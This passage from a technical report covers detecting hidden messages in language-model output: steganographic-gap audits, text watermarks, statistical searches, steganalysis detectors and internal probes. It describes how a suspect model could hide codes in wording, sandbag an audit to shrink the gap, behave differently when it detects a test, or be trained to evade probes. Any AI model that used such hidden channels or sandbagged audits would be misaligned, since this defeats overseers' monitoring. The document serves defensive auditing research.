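With the favourable or unfavourable reading, the receiver was always right and the outsider was right 72% of the time. That is close to the 70% achievable from the applicant's finances alone, so the outsider was probably ignoring the tone and looking at income and expenses. In the other experiment, the tone covered the whole summary, and the outsider had no training in how to weigh the evidence. One reader can therefore pick up the same sort of signal that another misses, depending on what each pays attention to.

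The original summaries produced a positive gap for every code, including the two that no faithful paraphrase could remove. Detecting such codes is the measure's main advantage over paraphrasing. The gap can also help check a paraphraser, since it should fall to zero if paraphrasing has removed the code.

A negative gap is harder to interpret. The definition of usable information assumes the best possible reader. When the aggressive rewriting reversed the code that used two similar words, the best reader would have allowed for the reversal, but the trained receiver kept following the old code.

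### When the comparison is possible

An auditor can measure the gap only if three conditions hold. The auditor must be able to capture the text and give it to both readers. The auditor must also be able to test what the readers do with it without causing real damage, which rules out letting a model carry out a suspected instruction on a live system. Finally, the hidden message must have its effect during the test. If the message is an instruction to behave differently next month, neither reader gains anything from it today, and the gap is zero.

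Reasoning text usually meets all three conditions. Any number of models can read it, their answers are text or commands that can run on an isolated computer, and the reasoning is meant to help answer the question at hand.

Agents that browse the web or use other software are harder to test, because a hidden message may depend on something in their surroundings. Anwar and colleagues prove that leaving such a detail out of the test can reduce the measured gap to zero. Suppose the correct answer is yes or no, and the computer the agent will use is equally likely to have a certain file or not. The hidden bit means either "yes if the file is there, no if it isn't" or the reverse. In a test that leaves out whether the file exists, the bit is useless even to a receiver who decodes it. On the real computer, that receiver can check for the file and work out the answer. The missing detail could also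 be whether the model thinks it is in a test.

### Choosing the right question

An auditor can find a hidden message only by asking about something that the message helps with. Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of audit questions can catch every hidden message, because a message could help with none of the listed questions and still help with another. For instance, a label that identifies which model wrote the text would produce no gap on a maths problem or a loan decision.

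They reply that people hide messages to achieve something, as the prisoners did, and that an auditor's job is to prevent particular harms. The auditor can therefore ignore a message that affects none of those harms. They also prove that adding questions to the list never makes hiding a message easier, because a message escapes notice only if it is irrelevant to every question.

The reply is convincing when the auditor has a specific worry, such as a coding model giving itself the answers to the tests it has to pass, because the audit question is then obvious. It is less convincing for a code that emerged in training for a purpose nobody anticipated. For those cases, they suggest giving both readers the text along with a wide range of prompts and looking for consistent differences in the readers' responses. It would be difficult to tell whether those differences came from knowledge of the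 code or from ordinary differences in style or ability.

### A receiver that hides what it knows

The receiver in these tests is the model under suspicion, and it could reduce the gap by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If a text raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.50 and the outsider's by 0.20, the normalised gap would be 0.60. The receiver could bring the gap to zero by answering enough questions wrongly to cut its own gain to 0.20. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes sandbagging more plausible.

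Anwar and colleagues point out that any safety test based on behaviour has the same problem. They recommend comparing the receiver with several outsiders, which would make it harder for the receiver to judge how badly to perform. In the example, a second outsider with a gain of 0.35 would make the receiver look strangely poor at reading its own working. Auditors can also check whether the receiver performs consistently across tests. But none of their experiments included a receiver that was trying to escape detection, and Anwar and colleagues leave a version of the measure that can withstand one to future work.

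### A weaker reader or an uninformed one

A gap can also appear because the outsider is less able than the receiver. In the paper's minimal example, a coin that the readers can't see is worth 0 or 1, and the text is a single number, the coin's value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A reader who answers "1" whenever the number is above 0.5 is right 69% of the time. A reader who can't work out this rule and always answers "1" is right 50% of the time. The gap is 0.19, although the text contains no hidden message.

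Anwar and colleagues regard this as a useful warning, because an outsider who can't keep up with the receiver on open content is unfit to be a monitor. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a monitor can follow a text, but it doesn't help determine whether a model is using a code. For that, they suggest repeating the measurement with outsiders of different abilities. A gap that remains when the outsiders are very capable is stronger evidence of a code.

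The outsider may also perform below its ability. When the code was in the capital letters of headings, the outsider was right only 48% of the time, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. The coded summaries were longer and more cautious than the ones it had trained on, and it tended to accept every application. When the experimenters told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about a third of the original 52-point gap had come from unfamiliar style.

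The same remedy didn't help when the code was in the choice of risks. Those summaries raised concerns about matters that weren't in the application, such as the applicant's credit history. The receiver had learned to treat these concerns as a signal, but they misled the outsider. Anwar and colleagues think the large gap was genuine in this case.

A weak outsider can also make a code harder to detect. In the first cipher experiment, a smaller, 3-billion-parameter outsider solved only 15% of the GSM8K problems without help, compared with 32% for the receiver. It therefore had more to gain from reading a solution. With readable text, its gain was 0.78 and the receiver's was 0.59, so the gap was negative. Even with a quarter of the words enciphered, the outsider gained slightly more than the receiver, so an auditor who used only this outsider would have missed the cipher.

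In the experiments, the outsider was often a copy of the receiver without the special training, which made the two easy to compare. A good outsider is likely to be hardest to find when a developer tests its most capable model, where the test matters most, because the developer may have no other model of equal ability that it trusts. An earlier version of the same model would be the closest match, but it might already be able to read part of the code.

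## Watermarks: finding a planted pattern when the key is known

Measuring the steganographic gap requires a reader that knows the code, and the auditor may not be sure that a code exists. A watermark avoids both problems because the developer plants the pattern and keeps a secret key to it. Watermarks are therefore the clearest case of a content-free pattern that people can detect reliably.

### Counting green tokens

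Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple scheme that researchers still use as a baseline. For each new token, the program that runs the model does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with the key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always gives the same split, but nobody can predict the split without the key.
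3. It adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

If the fixed amount is 2, a green word that was as likely as a red one has an 88% chance of being chosen over it. But a red word that had a 99% probability still has at least 93%, so "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", even when "Obama" is red. The watermark therefore appears mainly where the model had several plausible words to choose from.

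The detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the user's question. The result is a z-score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens in the text and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. Text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of green tokens in such text.

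With 200 tokens and lists of equal size, the expected number of green tokens in an unmarked text is 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. A text with 140 green tokens has a z-score of 40/7.07, or about 5.7. About 8 unmarked texts in a billion would score that high. If someone rewrites the text and the count falls to 110, the z-score is about 1.4, which about 8% of unmarked texts would reach.

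Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4. At that threshold, a university that checked 100,000 essays without a watermark would wrongly flag about three of them. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 to catch the rewritten text would increase that number to about 8,000.

A faint pattern is easier to detect in a longer text. When 70% of the tokens are green, 100 tokens are enough for a z-score of 4. At 55%, the share left after the rewrite, reaching the same score takes 1,600 tokens.

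In a test on 200-token continuations of news articles, the detector identified 98.4% of the watermarked texts at the threshold of 4. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable, such as passages the model had memorised. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out the most predictable quarter of the texts, the detector identified all the remaining watermarked ones.

The false-alarm rates are correct only if green tokens turn up in unmarked text as if by independent coin flips. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that uses the full name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from a single flip. Kirchenbauer and colleagues correct for this by counting each repeated pair only once.

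Detection is easy here because the detector has the key and can calculate the expected rate with simple probability. Someone without the key has to look for side effects in the model's behavior, which *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) did successfully for several schemes. Hidden messages are even harder to detect, and Yan and colleagues found that most methods for detecting them have not yet caught up with large language models.

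### SynthID-Text and its tournament

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that keeps the probabilities the same on average.

The program chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It uses the key and the last four tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher number for that round advances, and the program breaks ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

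Suppose a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey", each with a 50% probability, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" has a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so the probability of "overcast" rises to 75%. After other preceding words, the numbers are just as likely to be reversed, and the probability falls to 25%. When both words have the same number, it stays at 50%. The average across these cases is 50%, so neither word becomes more common overall. But in 62.5% of cases the chosen word has a 1, compared with 50% without the tournament.

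Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, each adding a little less evidence than the one before. The detector's basic score is the average of all the 0s and 1s for the tokens in the text. In unmarked text these behave like fair coin flips, according to *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), so the expected score is 0.5. With 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the score averages 6,000 flips and has a standard error of about 0.0065. A score of 0.526 would be about as strong as a z-score of 4 in the green-list scheme.

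The watermark tends to make answers to the same question more alike, because the same key and the same four preceding tokens always favour the same words. This could mislead a researcher who asks a model the same question many times and expects the variation between answers to be random.

Google sent a random share of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unwatermarked one to find out whether users noticed any loss of quality. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, watermarking added 0.57% to the time per token. Google then turned the watermark on in its Gemini chatbots. The live experiment is strong evidence that the watermark does not bother users, but it did not measure how often the detector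 is right about text that people have copied, edited and mixed with their own.

### Which companies mark their text

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) listed a text watermark at Google but none at Anthropic or OpenAI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. About 190 organisations have signed the related code of practice, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*).

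Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows about pi can recognise the game afterwards. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and for many older ones.

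Most people cannot check for these watermarks. Anthropic limits access to its detector to some business customers and certain groups, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*), but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* mentions only images, video and audio, not text.

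In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, for example, the developer of a small European game asked whether the text it bought from Google was watermarked. A representative replied that it was not, then checked with colleagues and corrected the answer. The developer had examined a response and found no label, but had no way to test the words for a watermark.

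### A marked passage in a long document

People often paste a few generated paragraphs into a longer text they wrote themselves, which makes the watermark much harder to detect from the overall count. If 400 tokens from a green-list model are 70% green, their z-score is 8. If those tokens are part of a 12,000-token document whose other tokens are half green, the document has 6,080 green tokens instead of the expected 6,000, and its z-score is only about 1.5.

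In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a watermark from Meta whose detector addresses this problem by testing many overlapping stretches of a document as well as the whole. Each extra test could raise a false alarm, so the detector requires stronger evidence from any one stretch. When they put 400 marked tokens into Wikipedia text, testing the whole document stopped working once it reached around 4,000 tokens. Testing stretches still gave a clear detection at 12,000 tokens, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 10,000. It did worse in an 8,000-token document when they split the marked text into five pieces of about 80 tokens, because each piece contained too little evidence.

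Sander and colleagues also ran the detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded the rate they had calculated in advance. To compare TextSeal with SynthID-Text, they used a statistical test similar to the z-test instead of SynthID-Text's other detector, which learns from examples. One reason they gave was that the learned detector offers no controlled false-alarm rate. TextSeal did better in that comparison but still missed many short texts. In a test in five languages, with answers averaging 150 tokens, it detected 63.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

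Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked output picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. This trace could help a developer discover that someone has copied its model by distillation.

### Messages in the style of a sentence

The watermarks described so far show only whether a text is marked, so researchers call them zero-bit watermarks. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as the version of the model that wrote the text. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) and *MirrorMark* (2026) both propose watermarks of this kind. The technique is very close to steganography.

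Whether a watermark survives a rewrite depends largely on which feature of the text carries it. In the green-list scheme, a token's colour depends on the exact token before it, so changing one token can affect the colour of two. SynthID-Text uses the previous four tokens, so one change can disturb five positions. Light editing leaves most of the text intact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if all 1,000 tokens in a text started out green, changing 200 in the most damaging way would still leave 600 green and a z-score of 6.3. A paraphrase that rewords every sentence preserves few of the original token sequences, so little of the pattern remains.

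Some researchers have therefore tied the green list to the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. Rewording changes the meaning much less than it changes the tokens, so the detector can still rebuild roughly the same lists. Sander and colleagues left these schemes out of their comparison because the schemes need an extra model to represent meaning, which makes them harder to deploy.

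In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024; ICML 2025), Xu, Jia and colleagues put the pattern in the style of whole sentences. They trained two small paraphrasers, with 1.1 billion parameters each, to write in slightly different styles. To mark a text, one paraphraser rewrites the sentences that should carry a 0 and the other rewrites those that should carry a 1. A third model, the decoder, learns to tell the two styles apart. Training rewarded the paraphrasers for sentences that the decoder read correctly and that kept the original meaning.

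A 128-token text carried about 5.6 bits, and the decoder read 95.6% of them correctly. Xu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.998 with one paraphrase of each text, and above 0.9999 when they paraphrased each text five times and kept the version with the strongest watermark.

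A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many marked texts at a low false-alarm rate. With a single paraphrase, the method caught 98% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 78% at 0.01%. On chatbot answers outside its training data, its AUC was still 0.996, but it caught only 1.8% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. A learned decoder has no equivalent of the green-list scheme's expected rate of 50%, so its users have to measure false alarms again for each new kind of text.

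The pattern is also faintly visible. Xu and colleagues showed a GPT model ten sentences in each style and asked it to sort 2,000 more. It was right 57% of the time, which they describe as close to guessing. But guessing on 2,000 sentences would rarely reach even 53%, so the model had probably picked up a small part of the difference.

They then tested several watermarks after three kinds of automatic rewriting. The table gives the range of results across the three, with the catch rate measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

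| Watermark | AUC before rewriting | AUC after rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0–0.2% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 0.89 | 0.86 | 31–44% |
| Sentence style | 0.998 | 0.86–0.93 | 44–67% |
| Sentence style, decoder trained on altered text | not reported | 0.92–0.97 | 37–78% |

The green-list watermark disappeared completely, but it was at a disadvantage because Xu and colleagues had applied it while a small model paraphrased existing text, which leaves fewer free choices than writing something new. The sentence-style watermark weakened but remained detectable, probably because rewriting usually preserves the order of sentences and some of their style.

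The second row complicates this explanation, because Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme also works through the choice of tokens, yet its AUC hardly fell. Its catch rate did fall, from 61% to between 31% and 44%, but this is about the same proportional loss as for the sentence-style watermark, which caught 98% before rewriting. The scheme's detector allows for insertions and deletions when matching the text to the key, so the search method matters as well as the location of the pattern.

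No watermark that is only in a text's form can survive every faithful paraphrase because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a paraphrase could happen to restore the original, unmarked text, which has the same meaning. A pattern in the choice of content would survive, as it did in Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries, but a developer who planted one would be changing the information its model gives people.

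### When the pattern is supposed to be there

A watermark can look suspicious to someone who doesn't know about it. If an auditor asked which company's model had written a text, a detector with the key would do far better than an equally capable reader without it, so the steganographic gap would be large. Paraphrasing the text would make the detector fail while users noticed no difference, the same result the paraphrase test would give for a hidden channel. But the developer added the watermark deliberately, often to meet a legal duty.

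A developer that paraphrases all its model's answers to break up possible codes could therefore erase its own watermark. Anthropic warns that heavily paraphrased text may no longer carry a detectable watermark. The risk is greater for companies that build products on someone else's model. Developers in the Google forum thread cite European Commission guidelines that let them rely on the model provider's watermark, but if they later add a rewriting step, it could remove the watermark without anyone noticing.

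One solution is for the paraphraser to add its own watermark. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word, and the same should apply to a paraphrase. But the watermark would then identify the paraphraser, which may be a different company's model from the one that wrote the answer.

Developers who find an unexplained pattern in their model's output can start by running their own watermark detector. A positive result might account for the pattern, but it would not rule out a second pattern. SynthID-Text affects only how the program draws tokens from the model's probabilities. A code learned in training would change the probabilities themselves, so the same text could carry both.

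## Searching for an unknown pattern across many outputs

A watermark detector uses a key to determine what to count. An auditor who suspects a pattern but has no key must first decide where to look. Information theory helps narrow the search, because only some kinds of pattern can carry a message.

### What a fixed pattern can and can't do

If a model opens every answer with "Great question", the opening is completely predictable, so it has an entropy of zero bits. To use the opening to send a message that changes from one answer to the next, even a single yes-or-no choice, the model would sometimes have to open differently.

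A fixed opening can still show where a text came from. If half the answers in a collection come from a model that always begins with "Great question" and half from a model that never does, the first two words identify which model wrote each answer, which is one bit of information. A fixed opening can also act as a cue. If a model reading the text had learned in training to agree with anything that begins "Great question", the phrase would affect it every time without giving it new information.

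It is hard to be sure that a pattern never varies. If the phrase opened all of 3,000 answers, the model could still omit it about once in every 1,000. At that rate the opening would carry only about 0.01 bits per answer on average, but a rare omission could serve as an alarm. The sample might also lack a situation in which the model omits the phrase.

An auditor therefore searches for features that stay the same whatever the question, and for features that vary in ways the question doesn't explain.

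### Collecting the answers

Both searches can use the same set of answers:

1. Write a few hundred varied questions, so that fixed features stand out, and ask the model each one many times.
2. Add a private fact to each prompt that has no bearing on the question. For a shop's repair assistant, it could be whether the customer has an unpaid bill. Choose the version of the fact at random for each run.
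3. Record the form of each answer, including its opening words, list style, number of sentences, punctuation and the numerical codes of its characters.
4. Compare the answers written with the two versions of the fact.

The random choice in step 2 is essential because, in real records, customers with unpaid bills might ask different questions, and the answers would differ for that reason. When chance decides which prompts mention an unpaid bill, any consistent difference must come from the prompt. The two versions should also have the same layout, because a model may imitate the layout of its prompt.

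To interpret a fixed feature, the auditor needs other models' answers to the same questions. Nearly every model ends its sentences with punctuation, so that habit doesn't distinguish one from another. Sun and colleagues automated this comparison by training a classifier to recognise models from layout alone.

### The permutation test

Suppose the model answers one question about cleaning a bicycle chain 40 times, 20 times with each version of the fact. These counts are invented:

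| Private fact | Numbered list | Bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill | 14 | 6 |
| No unpaid bill | 6 | 14 |

The first group has eight more numbered lists than the second. A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If the fact had no effect, each answer would have been just as likely to appear with either version, so the auditor can shuffle the labels "unpaid" and "not unpaid" among the 40 answers, recount the lists in each group, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of eight or more in either direction, here about 2.6%.

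The test works for almost any feature. To test sentence counts, the auditor compares the average number of sentences in each group instead of the number of lists. The shuffling has to match the way the experiment assigned the facts. With many questions, the auditor shuffles labels only among answers to the same question. If one fact applied to a whole conversation, all the answers in that conversation must still share one label after shuffling.

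A p-value of 2.6% is below the usual 5% threshold, but the auditor has probably tested more than list style. Suppose the auditor tests 40 features and the model is hiding nothing. At the 5% threshold, the auditor should expect two false alarms (40 × 0.05). If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 features, the 5% threshold becomes 0.125% for each feature, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the features are related. The invented result for list style does not meet this stricter threshold.

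The auditor shouldn't dismiss the list-style pattern yet. With twice as many answers and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.07%, low enough to pass. It would take less work to collect new answers and test only list style on them. Because this is a single test chosen in advance, the ordinary 5% threshold applies.

### How small a leak the search can find

If the true rates of numbered lists were 70% with one version of the fact and 30% with the other, the presence or absence of a list would carry about 0.12 bits per answer about the unpaid bill. If the rates were 55% and 50%, it would carry only about 0.002 bits. The auditor would then need roughly 3,300 answers with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference among 40 features. A receiver would also struggle, needing more than 500 answers to accumulate a single bit.

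The search would miss some codes. A model might use both a numbered list and an exclamation mark, or neither, when the bill is unpaid, and exactly one of them when it is paid. Each feature could then appear in half of the answers in each group, so only the combination would reveal the fact. Forty features make 780 pairs, so testing every pair would require a much stricter threshold. Alternatively, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the fact from all the features at once, then test it on new answers. This needs only one significance test, but the classifier must be able to learn the combination.

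A code that depends on the preceding words, as the green-list watermark does, is even harder to find, because simple word counts may show very little. The auditor also has to choose the right private fact, just as measuring the steganographic gap requires the right audit question.

A dependence may be only a habit, such as writing more tersely to people in debt. But anyone who noticed it could guess who had an unpaid bill, so the shop would have a privacy problem either way.

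### Characters that readers cannot see

Invisible characters are the easiest hidden channel to close. Computers store each character as a number, and some numbers stand for characters with no width. Others stand for letters that look the same but belong to different alphabets, such as the Latin "a" (97) and its Cyrillic look-alike (1072). Yan and colleagues list hiding methods that use such characters, along with methods based on spacing, fonts, and British or American spelling.

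A program can check every character against a list of permitted ones and remove or report any others. For an English-language shop assistant, the list might contain letters, digits, common punctuation, the ordinary space and the line break. The auditor doesn't need to know the hidden code or collect many answers, because one forbidden character is enough to raise an alarm.

Which invisible characters are safe to delete depends on the language. Persian uses one to control how letters join, and some emojis use another to combine several symbols into one. Deleting every invisible character would damage Persian text and these emojis.

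Permitted characters can also carry information. A double space passes a check of individual characters, so the program should reduce it to a single space. "Colour" and "color" also pass, and checking their characters against a list of codes can't show whether the model had a reason to choose one spelling. The auditor has to test that choice statistically, as with list style.

### Detectors that judge one text at a time

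Steganalysis usually treats detection as a classification problem. A program scores a text and flags it as containing a hidden message if the score is above a threshold. The program doesn't have to recover the message.

The first detectors used hand-designed statistics to find messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. Few writers use "commence" as often as "begin", so word frequencies could reveal the hiding scheme. Later schemes kept the frequencies unchanged to defeat these detectors.

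Researchers then trained neural networks to detect hidden messages, using examples of texts with and without them. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 of these detectors and found only five that could use large language models. The standard test sets are also old, with 46 of the 60 detectors tested on a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 on film reviews from 2011.

Yan and colleagues don't compare the detectors' accuracy, but *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds on the same texts. Half of the texts were human writing, and the other half came from GPT-2, an early language model, with messages hidden by one of three schemes. The table shows the range of accuracy across the schemes. Guessing would give 50%.

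| Detector | Film reviews | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier trained classifiers | 67–82% | 61–79% | 63–72% |
| ChatGPT, given 32 examples | 66–70% | 59–67% | 49–61% |
| Bloomz and Llama, not trained for the task | 43–54% | 47–51% | 50–56% |
| Bloomz and Llama, trained for the task | 86–91% | 83–90% | 75–82% |

Asking an untrained language model whether a text hid a message did not work. On one set of tweets, the untrained Llama flagged 96% of those with a hidden message, but only about half of the tweets it flagged had one. Trained models did much better, though their accuracy was still below 80% for sentences of fewer than 10 tokens.

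These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current model could detect. The comparison also has a more basic flaw, because all the hidden messages were in machine-written text and all the ordinary texts were written by humans. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising GPT-2's writing.

One result suggests that this happened. Bai and colleagues also tested a general detector on messages hidden with Discop, a scheme that, according to Yan and colleagues, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged at every step. Text written this way should look exactly like ordinary text from the same model, but the detector was right 85% of the time on film reviews. It was most likely detecting the difference between GPT-2's writing and that of human reviewers. A fairer test would compare texts from the same model with and without hidden messages.

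Even a detector with high accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when hidden messages are rare. On film reviews with one of the other hiding schemes, the general detector caught 935 of 1,000 hidden messages and wrongly flagged 53 of 1,000 ordinary reviews. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a message. At those rates, in a million texts, the detector would find 935 of the 1,000 messages and raise about 53,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the texts it flagged would contain a message.

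### Cachin's definition of a secure hiding scheme

Better detectors would help only if there is a difference to detect. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defines the security of a hiding scheme by how much its output differs from ordinary text. The definition dates from 1998 and uses a quantity called relative entropy:

D = Σ P(x) · log2(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of text x in ordinary writing, Q(x) is its probability when the writer is hiding messages, and the sum covers every possible text. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

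If a model normally uses bullets for half its lists but for 70% of them when it is hiding a message, then D = 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.3), or about 0.126 bits per list. Cachin proves that D limits every possible detector. For example, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^−D of hidden messages. If it sees only one list from this model, it must miss at least about 92% of them.

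The main reason to search a large collection of outputs instead of judging each one separately is that evidence builds up over many texts. An auditor who flags the model when at least 9 lists in 10 have bullets will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, but will miss the change 85% of the time. If the auditor checks 100 lists and flags the model when at least 62 have bullets, the false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but the auditor misses the change only about 3% of the time.

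If D is zero, a detector can do no better than guess, however many texts it checks. Cachin calls such a scheme perfectly secure. Someone who controls the program that draws a model's tokens can achieve this by replacing the program's random numbers with an encrypted message, which looks just as random. Yan and colleagues compare six provably secure schemes, four of which leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

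The proofs depend on an accurate description of ordinary text. Cachin gives the example of prisoners who send each other strings of random bits. If random strings were normal in their letters, an encrypted message would be undetectable, but no warden would allow such letters. Similarly, Yan and colleagues point out that matching a language model's probabilities doesn't guarantee that the text will look natural to people.

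### Why reasoning text has no ordinary version to compare with

The definition assumes that the warden knows how ordinary text is distributed. If an outside program hides messages in a model's output, an auditor can come close to knowing this distribution by running the same model without the program. That isn't possible if the model learned the code during training, because no copy of the model exists that had the same training without the code.

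Every substitute for ordinary reasoning text has a drawback. People don't write out their reasoning the way models do. The base model lacks the code, but also everything else the model learned from reinforcement learning. An earlier checkpoint may already have part of the code. Anwar and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing readers of the same text.

Retraining a model for any purpose changes its output, and hiding a message may add little to that change. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, calculate how small the addition could be. Suppose a model gives the most likely next token a probability of 50% and the second most likely 30%, and the message requires the second. Training only has to move both to about 40% to make them equally likely. This changes the distribution by about 0.04 bits of relative entropy, far less than Westphal and colleagues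 expect from ordinary retraining.

They use this example to argue that a model could hide 10 bits in every token without standing out, but this is too optimistic for the attacker. Ten bits per token means dividing the vocabulary into 1,024 groups and always choosing from the group the message requires. The most likely token in that group would rarely be the model's second choice, and raising an unlikely token to the top would change the probabilities much more than raising the second choice. The example is more realistic for one bit per token, the rate they used in their experiments.

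An auditor who controls the prompt has an advantage over Cachin's warden, who sees only the answers. Suppose half of the shop's customers have unpaid bills, and the model gives those customers bulleted lists and everyone else numbered lists. If the model previously chose between the two formats at random with equal probability, the overall proportions stay the same and the warden can't detect the change. An auditor who varies whether the prompt includes an unpaid bill would see the connection almost at once. Encryption would remove this advantage, because without the key the answers would look unrelated to the unpaid bill.

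### Looking for the secret inside the model

A model that hides a fact in its wording has to use that fact when choosing the words. Someone who can inspect the model's internal calculations may therefore find the fact there, even if the output looks innocent. Westphal and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to leak secrets.

In the scenario, a bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep confidential data in-house. An attacker has already altered the model so that it hides any secret in a prompt inside a fluent answer, which the bank then publishes. In the experiments, each secret was a string of four letters, encoded as 32 bits and spread over 32 tokens.

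A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from these numbers by giving each one a weight and adding up the results. Westphal and colleagues tested their probes as follows:

1. They put 1,000 different secrets into general requests, such as asking for a short story. The requests were unlike the ones they had used to train the models to leak.
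2. They recorded the numbers from four evenly spaced layers while each model wrote 32 tokens.
3. They trained the probes on 800 of the secrets and tested them on the other 200.
4. They did the same with the unaltered base models and compared the results.

The secret is in the prompt, so some trace of it may appear in any model's calculations. A comparison with base models is therefore needed to test whether the secret is easier to extract from the altered models.

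One set of probes predicted the individual bits, which requires knowing how the attacker encoded the secret. At the final layer, these probes were right 95–100% of the time in most of the altered models, compared with about 60% in the base models. They were less accurate for one of the four encoding methods. High accuracy at the final layer is not very surprising, because that layer determines the next token, which carries the bit.

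The other probes are more useful to a defender, because they don't require knowledge of the encoding. They predict a numerical representation of the secret's letters. The researchers scored them by cosine similarity, where 0 means no resemblance to the true representation and 1 means a perfect match. In one Llama model whose training data was one-quarter ordinary instructions, the score rose from 0.18 before the alteration to 0.51 after it. The probes scored higher on all 16 models with this mixed training than on the base models.

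Westphal and colleagues also scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. The probes that predicted letters still did better on the altered models in most cases, but not on a version of Ministral whose weights had all been retrained. The probes that predicted bits gave a clear result in only three of eight cases. A probe can therefore detect that a model is processing a secret unusually even when the secret can't be recovered from the output.

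In a follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for deciding when to raise an alarm. They altered five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and used secrets made from any four of 95 characters. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on unaltered models and flagged a model only if the probe exceeded the threshold at every layer they examined. A linear probe and a small neural network each flagged four of the five models. Each missed a different model, so together they caught all five. An attacker can train a model to evade both probes, but using a narrower set of test prompts made the evasive models detectable again.

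The 5% rate applies to unaltered models. Innocent retraining could also make a secret easier to extract, for instance by teaching a model to attend more closely to names and codes in its prompt. Before rejecting a flagged model as compromised, a bank would need to know how often the probes flag innocently retrained models.

The probes also require access to the model's internal numbers. Developers and users of open-weight models have this access, but customers who only receive text do not. Someone also has to choose the secret in advance, because a probe learns to find only what its training examples contain. If the model were leaking whether a person was watching, probes trained on four-letter codes could miss it.

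## Filler and illegible text in model reasoning

A model's reasoning text may contain passages that seem unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots, a phrase repeated a dozen times, or words that make no sense in context. There are three main explanations. The model may be using the extra tokens as room for computation, in which case it hardly matters which tokens they are. The passage may be left over from training and no longer do anything. Or it may be a code, whose particular words carry information that the model uses later. Only a code is a hidden channel, but extra computation also matters for safety because the text reveals nothing about what the model computed.

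### How meaningless tokens can help

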